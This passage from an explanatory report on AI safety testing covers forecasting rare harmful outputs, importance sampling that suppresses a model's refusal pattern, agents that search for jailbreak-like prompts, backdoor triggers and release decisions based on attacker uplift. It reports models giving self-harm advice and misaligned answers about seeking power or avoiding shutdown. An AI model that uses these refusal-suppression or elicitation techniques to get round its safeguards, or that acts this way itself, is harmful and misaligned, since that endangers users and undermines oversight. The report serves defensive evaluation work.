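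In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any answer that contained the key word. Forecasts of worst-query risk were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. They were right 75% of the time about whether any query would have an elicitation probability above one half. A key word is a weak sign of harm, because an answer can contain it without helping an attacker.

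The method also worked on queries from users who weren't attacking the model. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts that set Claude up as an assistant for sales, medicine and other fields, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. The researchers acknowledge that a model's multiple-choice answers may differ from what it would do as an agent.

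### Making rare failures common

These forecasts require elicitation probabilities, which most of the experiments approximated with the probability of one sentence. Angell and colleagues instead use importance sampling to estimate the probability of *any* harmful answer to a given request. They sample answers from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves far more often, then correct for the alteration.

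The correction is possible because a language model assigns a probability to every text it could write. Let $M(y \mid x)$ be the original model's probability of giving answer $y$ to request $x$, and $M'(y \mid x)$ the altered copy's. Let $h(y)$ be 1 if the judge marks $y$ as harmful and 0 if not. With $k$ answers $y_1, \dots, y_k$ from the altered copy, the estimate is

$$\hat{p}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{M(y_i \mid x)}{M'(y_i \mid x)}\, h(y_i).$$

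For example, suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times and the altered copy gives the same answer once in five. Each harmful answer from the copy counts as 1/2,000 of a failure. If the copy gives 500 answers, about 100 are harmful, and together they count as 0.05 of a failure. Dividing by 500 gives one in 10,000, the correct rate. If the original model gave 500 answers, there would be a 95% chance that none were harmful.

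To make the copy, the researchers compare the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests to find a pattern associated with refusing. They partly suppress this pattern as the copy writes. Stronger suppression produces more harmful answers, but these answers resemble the original model's less, and the estimate becomes unstable. The researchers therefore blend the copy's word choices with the original's, switch to the original partway through an answer, and use a tenth of the requests to find the best settings.

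The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many answers. With 1,000 answers per request, most of its estimates were close to those from ordinary sampling with 10,000. It also worked for flattery and invented facts, and the reduction in answers was largest where the failure was rarest. But it requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single questions to models that don't reason before answering.

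They could check accuracy only for failures common enough to appear in 10,000 ordinary answers. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) checked rarer ones in *PosteriorBench*. They collected 50 million answers to each of 20 prompts from a very small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and counted harmless stand-ins for misbehaviour, such as swearing or mentioning goblins. The rates in their 21 test cases ranged from about one in ten to one in 100,000.

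In nine of the 21 cases, suppressing or amplifying internal patterns didn't produce the behaviour often enough to meet the benchmark's 10% minimum. Another method was to have a language model write system prompts that encourage the behaviour and pick the best of them. Its estimates were off by a factor of roughly 20 to 90 on average. The most accurate method was off by a factor of three to four, but it first needed millions of samples from the original model, and importance sampling is supposed to avoid the need for so many.

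When an altered model differed too much from the original for the number of samples, the estimate was usually too low. Suppose 90% of a model's harmful answers are polite explanations and 10% are crude, but the altered copy almost always produces crude ones. Most estimates would then cover only the crude answers. Occasionally, the copy would produce a polite explanation, which would get an enormous weight and make the estimate far too high. The method is correct on average over many repetitions, but a developer who runs it once will probably underestimate the risk.

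Yang and colleagues point out that the method of Angell and colleagues needs examples of the failure to build and tune the altered copy, and that finding them can be as hard as the original problem. They instead train the copy's weights with a signal that rewards progress towards the failure before it has ever occurred. For events such as the appearance of particular tokens, with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, this was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even with training included. They tested it on models with at most 2.6 billion parameters, and nobody has yet shown such a gain for dangerous behaviour in a leading model.

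### The same request in other words

An accurate estimate for one request may say little about the same request in other words, as with the request about xenophobic attitudes. The probability of a harmful answer often shifted by several orders of magnitude among the 309 requests that Angell and colleagues had reworded. Another of these requests asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. These were the estimates for the original wording and for the most harmful of its 25 rewordings:

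| Model | Original wording | Worst rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 5 in a trillion | 1.5 in 1,000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 in 10 million | 1.4 in 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 14 in 100 |

The high estimates are more trustworthy than the low ones, because the researchers sampled ordinary answers to the most harmful rewordings and got similar rates. Nobody could check an estimate of five in a trillion that way, and importance sampling tends to underestimate, so the true gap for Phi-4 may be far smaller than 300-million-fold. The 14% rate for Qwen is still high enough to matter. If users chose the 25 rewordings equally often and the other 24 never failed, the model would give a harmful answer about once in 180 times.

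Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to predict the worst elicitation probability among unseen queries, and the predictions were close. This test was easier than the one by Jones and colleagues because there were only a little more than twice as many unseen queries as queries used for the estimates. Angell and colleagues also seem to have split the rewordings at random, in which case most unseen queries were rewordings of requests already in the test.

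### What the propensity bound bounds

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, had a related problem when it trained AI agents to search for prompts that elicit a given behaviour. Earlier agents of this kind, described in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025), had a 100% attack success rate on a subset of AdvBench. Rarer behaviours were harder to elicit because the agents almost never received a reward, as Schwettmann explains in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*. An agent that sees a few dozen answers can't distinguish a prompt that works once in 100,000 times from one that never works.

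Transluce's 2025 solution was the *propensity bound* (PRBO). Its summary on *3b1b Talent*, the recruitment page of the maths video channel 3Blue1Brown, describes the PRBO as a lower bound on "how often and how much" a model's responses meet criteria written in ordinary language. Like importance sampling, it uses a second model that shows the behaviour more often. An agent rewarded for raising the bound can then earn more for moving it from one in a billion to one in 10 million, long before the tested model shows the behaviour in an ordinary sample.

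Xun and colleagues describe a score from the same Transluce work that probably amounts to the bound for behaviours that either occur or don't. Let $s$ be the share of the second model's answers that show the behaviour. Then

$$\log p(x) \;\ge\; \log s + \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{M(y \mid x)}{M'(y \mid x)}\right],$$

where the average is over the second model's answers that show the behaviour. The difference between the two sides measures how much those answers differ from the ones the tested model would give when it shows the behaviour. If they have the same distribution, the two sides are equal.

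Suppose the second model shows the behaviour in 20% of its answers. The tested model is 1/200 as likely as the second model to give half of these answers, and 1/20,000 as likely to give the other half. Importance sampling averages these two ratios and multiplies by 20%, which gives an elicitation probability of about one in 2,000. The bound averages the logarithms of the ratios instead and gives one in 10,000. This is about five times lower than the actual probability, but averaging logarithms makes the result depend less on a few answers with extreme weights.

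The bound applies to one model's answers to one prompt. A high value supports an existence claim about that prompt, subject to sampling error and mistakes by the judge. A low value is inconclusive, because the second model may be a poor imitation. By contrast, a test that finds no failures can put an upper limit on the failure rate but not a lower one. The bound also doesn't measure prevalence, because it leaves out how often anyone would type the prompt. Schwettmann says that likelihood has to come from real user data or realistic simulated users.

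Using the bound as a guide, Transluce's agents found ordinary-looking prompts that led models to encourage self-harm. In one case, a Qwen model advised an anxious, depressed user to cut their own skin. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), a later Transluce project, catalogues over 1,300 patterns of strange or harmful behaviour in six newer open-weight models. Some appear in 1% of responses to the relevant prompts, and others in nearly all.

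The project also shows how a search can exploit errors in its judge. An early version of the judge for self-harm counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful. An agent rewarded for finding self-harm could have learned to ask about ice, and any bound on its success would have been a bound on how often it could trigger this error. The researchers therefore had people review what the search found, and revised the judge's criteria until its verdicts matched theirs.

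### Where extrapolation fails

Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test. A deployment of a billion queries is a million times larger than a test of 1,000. They expect the method to extend to such volumes because the additional distance is modest on a logarithmic scale. But small errors in the fitted line grow as it is extended. In the invented example, the forecast for 10 million queries was about 16%. It would have been 4% if the worst query in the test had been about three times less likely to produce a failure, and 39% if it had been three times more likely. Fitting ten scores instead of two reduces this sensitivity, but Jones and colleagues warn that their forecasts still depend on which queries happen to be in the test.

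The method also assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. The simulated attackers wrote all their queries before seeing any of the model's answers. A real attacker who gets a partial answer will follow up on it, and someone who finds a working jailbreak may publish it. The line covers only more attempts of the same kind, so it can't predict the effect of a new kind of attack.

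Jones and colleagues suggest continuing the forecasts after release. A developer could track the highest elicitation probability among real queries and refit the line as new ones arrive. This would help with gradual changes in what users ask but give little warning of a jailbreak that spreads within hours.

Some failures have no near misses to extrapolate from. In a test of 1,000 queries to the concentrated model, there is a 99.9% chance that every elicitation probability is zero. The score for a probability of zero is minus infinity, so there is no line to fit, and the model would look equally safe after any number of queries until the test included a bad one. A model trained to misbehave only when a prompt contains a secret phrase would produce this pattern. Importance sampling over answers wouldn't help, because it estimates the failure rate for a request that the tester already has.

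For this reason, the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that searching for bad inputs can't make anyone confident that a model will never behave catastrophically. It calls for methods that estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure without first finding an input that causes one.

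## Which quantity should decide a release

No test can show that a model has no failures left, so a developer deciding whether to release it has to estimate how much harm the remaining ones will do. Ordinary users come across failures by accident, and the harm grows with how much they use the model. Attackers look for failures, so the harm they do depends on how many attackers there are and whether they succeed before giving up.

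### Adding up the harm

Expected harm is a sum over kinds of user. With one group of ordinary users and one group of attackers, it is

$$\text{expected harm per year} = \underbrace{N \times r \times h}_{\text{ordinary users}} + \underbrace{M \times s \times u \times H}_{\text{attackers}}.$$

A developer that expects several kinds of attacker, such as lone amateurs and criminal gangs, adds a term for each. The quantities come from different places:

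| Quantity | What supplies it |
|---|---|
| $N$, responses a year | Usage records and sales forecasts |
| $r$, prevalence of failures | Replayed conversations before release, samples of real traffic afterwards |
| $h$, average harm of an ordinary failure | Incident reports and judgement |
| $M$, serious attackers a year | Threat intelligence and expert estimates |
| $s$, chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards within their budget | Red teaming with a similar budget |
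| $u$, added chance of harm once they get past | Experiments that compare people with and without the model |
| $H$, harm of a completed attack | Expert estimates |

Tests of the model help estimate only three of the seven quantities ($r$, $s$ and $u$). Showing that a failure exists doesn't give a value for any of them, because it means only that $s$ is above zero for an attacker with enough time. An attack success rate can be used as an estimate of $s$ if the red team has about the same skill, tools and budget as the real attackers.

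The added chance of harm, $u$, is a difference, whereas the uplift measure that Vaccaro and colleagues propose is a ratio. A model that raises a novice's chance of success from 5% to 6% has a ratio of 1.2 and a $u$ of 0.01. A model that raises the chance from one in a million to one in 100,000 has a ratio of 10, but its $u$ is only nine in a million, so it adds about a thousandth as much risk per attacker as the first model.

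Good measurements of $u$ are scarce. Vaccaro and colleagues say that existing uplift studies, including those by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, have small samples and lack control conditions. An uplift study is unnecessary when the model does the damage itself, because $u$ is then close to 1.

### Frequent accidents or easier attacks

Suppose a developer can release one of two models. Model A has 2 ordinary failures a day, and attackers get past its safeguards half the time. Model B has 20 ordinary failures a day, but attackers succeed only 5% of the time. Either model would attract 10 serious attackers a year. Let an ordinary failure cost 1 unit of harm and a successful attack cost $C$ units on average, where $C$ is $u \times H$. The harm in a year is then

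$$\text{A: } 365 \times 2 + 10 \times 0.5 \times C = 730 + 5C,$$

$$\text{B: } 365 \times 20 + 10 \times 0.05 \times C = 7{,}300 + 0.5C.$$

The two are equal when $4.5C = 6{,}570$, or $C = 1{,}460$. A is the better release if a successful attack costs less than that, and B is better if it costs more.

Whether 1,460 units is a lot depends on how much harm one unit represents. Suppose an ordinary failure is an unsafe reply to a suicidal user, and one such reply in 1,000 leads to a death. Then B is better if a successful attack causes more than 1.46 deaths on average. Attacks aimed at building a biological weapon could exceed that average even if they rarely led to any deaths. If getting past the safeguards enabled one attacker in 1,000 to kill 5,000 people, the average would be five deaths. If the attackers only wanted the model to write insults, A would be better.

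The number of attackers ($M$) and the harm from each successful attack ($C$) affect the choice only through their product. B is better whenever $M \times C$ is above 14,600 units a year, which requires more than 146 units of harm per successful attack with 100 attackers, or more than 14,600 with one.

The developer could also release neither model and keep its current one in service. To compare that option with releasing A or B, it would have to weigh the benefits of each model as well as the harms, since a new model that does slightly more harm than the current one may also be far more useful.

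### From red-team hours to a risk estimate

The attackers' half of the sum is harder to estimate. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to estimate it. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The example, written with researchers from the AI Security Institute (AISI), concerns a hypothetical developer whose assistant could help novices cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The argument is that the safeguards keep the expected harm below a threshold $T$. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that this is useful because developers who can set thresholds on measurements of their safeguards can openly base release decisions on those measurements.

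The estimate takes four steps:

1. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that represent what an attacker would need to ask.
2. Red-teamers try to get the requests answered, in any order they like. The developer grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the model would be without safeguards. Plotting the requests fulfilled against the time spent gives an *evasion-cost curve* for each red-teamer.
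3. The developer adds time for account bans. It doesn't actually ban the red-teamers, because they would then spend less time looking for jailbreaks. A separate team measures how long it takes to get round a ban, and the developer adds that time whenever a red-teamer would have lost an account.
4. An *uplift model* converts the combined curve into a change in the risk of misuse.

The uplift model treats safeguards as a delay. Let $p_{\text{pre}}(t)$ be the chance that a novice succeeds after $t$ days of work with an unprotected model, making $Q$ requests a day. It takes $r/Q$ days to make $r$ requests (here $r$ is a number of requests and not the prevalence). If getting past the safeguards takes $E(r)$ extra days in total, the novice has the same chance of success as before, but later:

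$$p_{\text{post}}\big(r/Q + E(r)\big) = p_{\text{pre}}(r/Q).$$

Some people will have given up by then. With $a$ attempts a year, damage $D$ per success, and a distribution $f(t)$ of the time that people are willing to spend, the risk is

$$R_{\text{post}} = aD\int_0^\infty p_{\text{post}}(t)\,f(t)\,dt.$$

The developer calculates the same integral for a world without the assistant, using a novice's chance of success with other tools, and subtracts it to find the risk that the assistant adds. In the formula for expected harm, $a$ and $D$ correspond to $M$ and $H$, and the difference between the integrals replaces $s \times u$.

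If the estimated risk is above $T$, the developer doesn't release the assistant. After a release, the red team keeps searching, and may use jailbreaks from social media or buy them on black markets, as an attacker could. If the estimate is on track to exceed $T$, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

To see whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made every safeguard useless. With their example settings, the risk took three months to reach the threshold, because novices needed time to use the assistant's help. They say the one-month limit is arbitrary and would be too long if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days. The approach is also hard to justify for harms that take only a few requests.

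### How long attackers would keep trying

The weakest input is probably $f(t)$, the distribution of time that attackers are willing to spend. A red team can measure how long a jailbreak takes, but not how long a would-be poisoner would keep trying. In the safety case, threat experts estimate this distribution by judgement.

An invented example shows how much depends on it. Ten novices a year start a project that takes 500 days without AI, 100 days with an unprotected model, and 400 days with a safeguarded one. Anyone who finishes has a 10% chance of causing the harm, and nobody can cause it sooner. The share of novices still trying after $t$ days is $e^{-t/m}$, where $m$ is their average patience. These are the attacks that each model adds to those that would happen anyway:

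| Average patience | Unprotected model | Safeguarded model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 days | one in 7 years | one in 3,400 years |
| 100 days | one in 3 years | one in 86 years |
| 200 days | one in 2 years | one in 19 years |

When attackers' average patience rises from 50 to 200 days, the unprotected model becomes about four times as dangerous, while the safeguarded one becomes about 180 times as dangerous. Strong safeguards deter all but the most persistent attackers, so the estimate depends on how many of them there are, and experts know less about that than about the rest of the distribution.

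How the time needed to evade safeguards grows with the number of requests also matters. The 300-day delay might come from 100 requests that each take three days to get past the safeguards. Someone with a universal jailbreak has to find it only once. AISI's experts found one in about seven hours. If an attacker found one that quickly, the project would take little more than 100 days, about as long as it would without safeguards.

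Fast repairs can prevent this. The developer in the safety case retrains its filters and the assistant on newly discovered jailbreaks every 24 hours. Its experts judge that a novice can't make use of more than three answers a day, so in the red-team test the developer also retrains after every three fulfilled requests. If each jailbreak took seven hours to find and stopped working after three answers, 100 requests would take 238 hours of searching, or about 30 working days. That is a real obstacle, but it is only a tenth of the 300-day delay.

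Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model and say that some are false, though a developer can make all of them conservative. One is that the number of attempts each year is fixed. A capable assistant might tempt people who would otherwise never have tried, and a developer would have to raise $a$ to account for them. The uplift model also covers only novices, whom the paper defines as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The claim that the assistant adds no serious risk by other routes, such as helping experts, depends on how experts assess the results of its capability tests.

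The safety case sets more careful requirements for the red team. Its members must be more skilled than the novices they stand in for, and they earn bonuses for getting past the safeguards. They should hold no shares in the developer, since shareholders might not want to find a reason to delay the release.

### When the inputs are guesses

An estimate based on guesses is still a guess, and people may trust it more than they should if it is stated as a precise figure. Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but they think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none.

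The choice between two models can be clear even when estimates of harm are very uncertain. Suppose experts agree only that there will be between 1 and 100 serious attackers a year, and that a successful attack causes between 20,000 and 20 million units of harm. Their estimates of $M \times C$ could then range from 20,000 to 2 billion units, a factor of 100,000. All of these are above the break-even point of 14,600, so B is the better release whichever estimate is right. A developer can therefore start with the break-even point and check whether serious estimates fall on both sides of it.

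A fixed threshold leaves much less room for error. Suppose the developer will accept at most one additional attack in 50 years. In the patience example, the safeguarded model passes if the novices' average patience is 50 or 100 days and fails if it is 200. The release then depends on the guess about patience, and no amount of red teaming can replace that guess.

If the three levels of patience are equally likely, the expected number of attacks is the average of the three rates, or about one in 46 years, and the model fails. With the middle guess alone, the rate is one in 86 years and the model would pass. The most pessimistic guess contributes 82% of the total. A developer who leaves out unlikely but bad possibilities will usually underestimate expected harm.

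A developer could instead use the most cautious value for every input. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly cautious evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies for no benefit.

A developer that skips the calculation still has to choose, and its choice implies a guess about $M \times C$, the yearly cost if every attack succeeded. Releasing A instead of B makes sense only if $M \times C$ is below 14,600 units. Writing the guess down at least lets other people dispute it. The formula is more reliable for ranking the options than for showing that any of them is safe.

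### Worst cases and rates

OpenAI uses red teaming and targeted evaluations for rare but severe risks, and simulated deployment for more common failures. Its system card for GPT-6 Astra has sections on jailbreaks and on a forecast from simulated use. This division fits the formula, since red teaming helps to estimate $s$ and simulation helps to estimate $r$.

In practice, developers do not always divide the tests this neatly. In June 2026, OpenAI said it was using the Challenging Prompts set for launch decisions, although scores on conversations selected for their difficulty measure neither $r$ nor $s$. The company said simulations had also informed its deployment decisions. Neither kind of test can measure the rate of an accident that happens to ordinary users once in 10 million messages. Assigning a test to each risk also does not help a developer choose between A and B, because that choice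 requires putting a value on the harm from an attack.

For catastrophic harms, some researchers would base the release decision on the worst case. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* takes this view, calling for proof of what a system cannot be made to do. The argument is strongest when a single successful attack would cause irreversible harm and nobody can measure how likely one is. But taken literally, the rule would block every release, since AISI has broken every system it examined.

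A worst-case test is more useful when applied to a model's capabilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, calls for testing dangerous capabilities on a version of the model that almost never refuses. This amounts to setting $s$ to 1 in the formula. If the attackers' term is tolerable even then, the developer needs no safeguards against that harm. Otherwise, the developer has to find out how hard the safeguards are to break.

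Yang and colleagues instead give priority to rates, arguing that safe deployment depends on how often failures might occur. A developer can use rates to add up the harm from different failures and to check its forecasts after release. Successful attacks also have a yearly rate, but a developer can't estimate it well from last month's traffic.

The two camps mostly argue about different terms of the same sum. Prevalence should decide the release of a companionship app whose model is too weak to help with weapons. For a model that can find unknown flaws in well-protected computer systems, the attackers' term matters more, and the developer needs to know how much effort attackers would need to find a failure and how much the model would then help them. If both terms are large, the developer can't base the decision on any single test result.

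### How much evidence a release needs

A developer can make two mistakes: releasing an unsafe model, or needlessly delaying an acceptable one. Kaur derives the evidence required from the cost of the first mistake divided by the cost of the second, a ratio called $L$. Releasing the model has the lower expected cost when the odds that it is unsafe are at most $1/L$. If the odds before testing were $O_0$, the test results have to multiply them by no more than

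$$\tau = \frac{1}{L\,O_0}.$$

Suppose releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying an acceptable one, and the developer starts with even odds that the model is unsafe. The tests must reduce those odds to 1 to 100. If an unsafe model fails on one prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable one fails half as often, that takes 9,204 prompts without a failure. Three failed attempts to break the model would also be enough, if the red team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones in each campaign.

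If a wrong release were 10,000 times as harmful as a delay, the number of prompts needed would only double, to 18,407, because each clean prompt multiplies the odds by the same factor. If the failure were ten times rarer, the developer would need ten times as many prompts. Rarity therefore increases the amount of testing needed more than severity does.

The starting belief also has a large effect. With $L$ at 100, a developer who thinks there is a 10% chance the model is unsafe needs 4,813 clean prompts, while one who thinks the chance is 1% needs only 21. A confident developer could use this rule to justify a release after hardly any testing, so a regulator that adopted it would have to set the starting odds itself.

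The ratio $L$ also depends on whether the developer can undo the release. If monitoring would reveal a problem and the developer could withdraw the model within a month, a wrong release would do roughly a twelfth as much harm as one that continued for a year. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so its developer should require stronger evidence. $L$ also depends on whether withholding the model means delaying or cancelling it, since a two-week delay to repeat a test costs far less than cancelling the product.

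Vaccaro and colleagues apply the same reasoning to uplift studies, where they consider a missed danger worse than a false alarm. They recommend recruiting enough participants to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, such as a fivefold uplift. If a study finds no significant effect, they want researchers to test whether the results rule out a dangerous effect before calling the model safe.

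In August 2026, OpenAI put the burden of proof on showing that a model was safe. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the company's highest level of concern for cyberattacks. More than three weeks later, after further tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached that level.

### What developers' frameworks and the EU code ask for

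Developers' policies come closest to using search effort and added risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, says that if a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, its developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This will probably require a strong case that the safeguards are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". A jailbreak that worked once, or that the developer blocked the next day, wouldn't necessarily defeat that case. For models that could help create new kinds of weapons, the standard extends to well-funded teams.

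These are recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to meet this standard for known weapons but says it can't guarantee that it will. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that the original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. Anthropic explains the change by arguing that the world could become less safe if careful developers paused while others carried on.

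Anthropic's current commitments are mostly about process. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the risk remaining after safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and a designated officer make the decision. If the argument depends heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. Anthropic also plans to improve its internal red team until the team is better at finding potential jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined. If such a team found no jailbreaks, that would be stronger evidence than the same result from a team that had never been compared with outsiders.

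OpenAI's framework counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Before releasing a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability, OpenAI identifies the ways the harm could happen and chooses safeguards against each. It also sets a measure of effectiveness and a threshold for every safeguard. An internal Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

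Astra reached "Critical", the level above "High". Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI should halt further development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework in August, as Astra neared the threshold. A rule constrains a developer less if the developer can rewrite it as a model approaches the limit. However, OpenAI had said in the 2025 version that it expected to update the framework before any model reached "Critical".

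GovAI says that frameworks of this kind served as a foundation for the EU's AI Act and for laws in California and New York. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with California's law and with the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the AI Act. The framework covers how OpenAI assesses and reduces risks from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, from harmful manipulation, and from loss of control over AI, as well as how it reports on models, responds to incidents and consults outside experts. OpenAI's announcement mentions no maximum failure rate and no minimum cost for a jailbreak.

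Neither developer's framework would decide between models A and B. Both frameworks focus on catastrophic or severe harm and leave everyday failures, such as a bad reply to a suicidal user, to other policies. If A and B both met the standard for attacks, the developer could release either one without comparing the two halves of the sum.

### Deciding what to repair

To choose a release, a developer compares the total harm from each option. To choose a repair, it needs to know how much harm the repair would prevent and how much work it would take. Suppose the developer releases B, and a successful attack does 10,000 units of harm. One repair would prevent one ordinary failure a day, or 365 units of harm a year. Another would lower the attackers' success rate from 5% to 4%, which would prevent $10 \times 0.01 \times 10{,}000 = 1{,}000$ units. If the two take equal work, the developer should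 begin with the second. If a successful attack did less than 3,650 units of harm, it should begin with the first.

A failure that justified a repair is poor evidence about the repaired model. If a red team needs seven hours to find a jailbreak and the developer blocks it, the release decision depends on how long the team needs to find another. If it found a second jailbreak in ten minutes, the repair would have achieved little.

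Repairs can also make the test less reliable by adapting the safeguards specifically to the red team's methods. To avoid this, the developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case trains on the red team's queries only through the rapid patching that would also happen after release.

A repair can also change which model is better to release. Suppose a stricter filter cut attackers' success rate against A from 50% to 5% but raised A's ordinary failures from 2 to 6 a day. A would then be as hard to attack as B and have fewer than a third as many ordinary failures, so it would be the better choice however much harm a successful attack caused.
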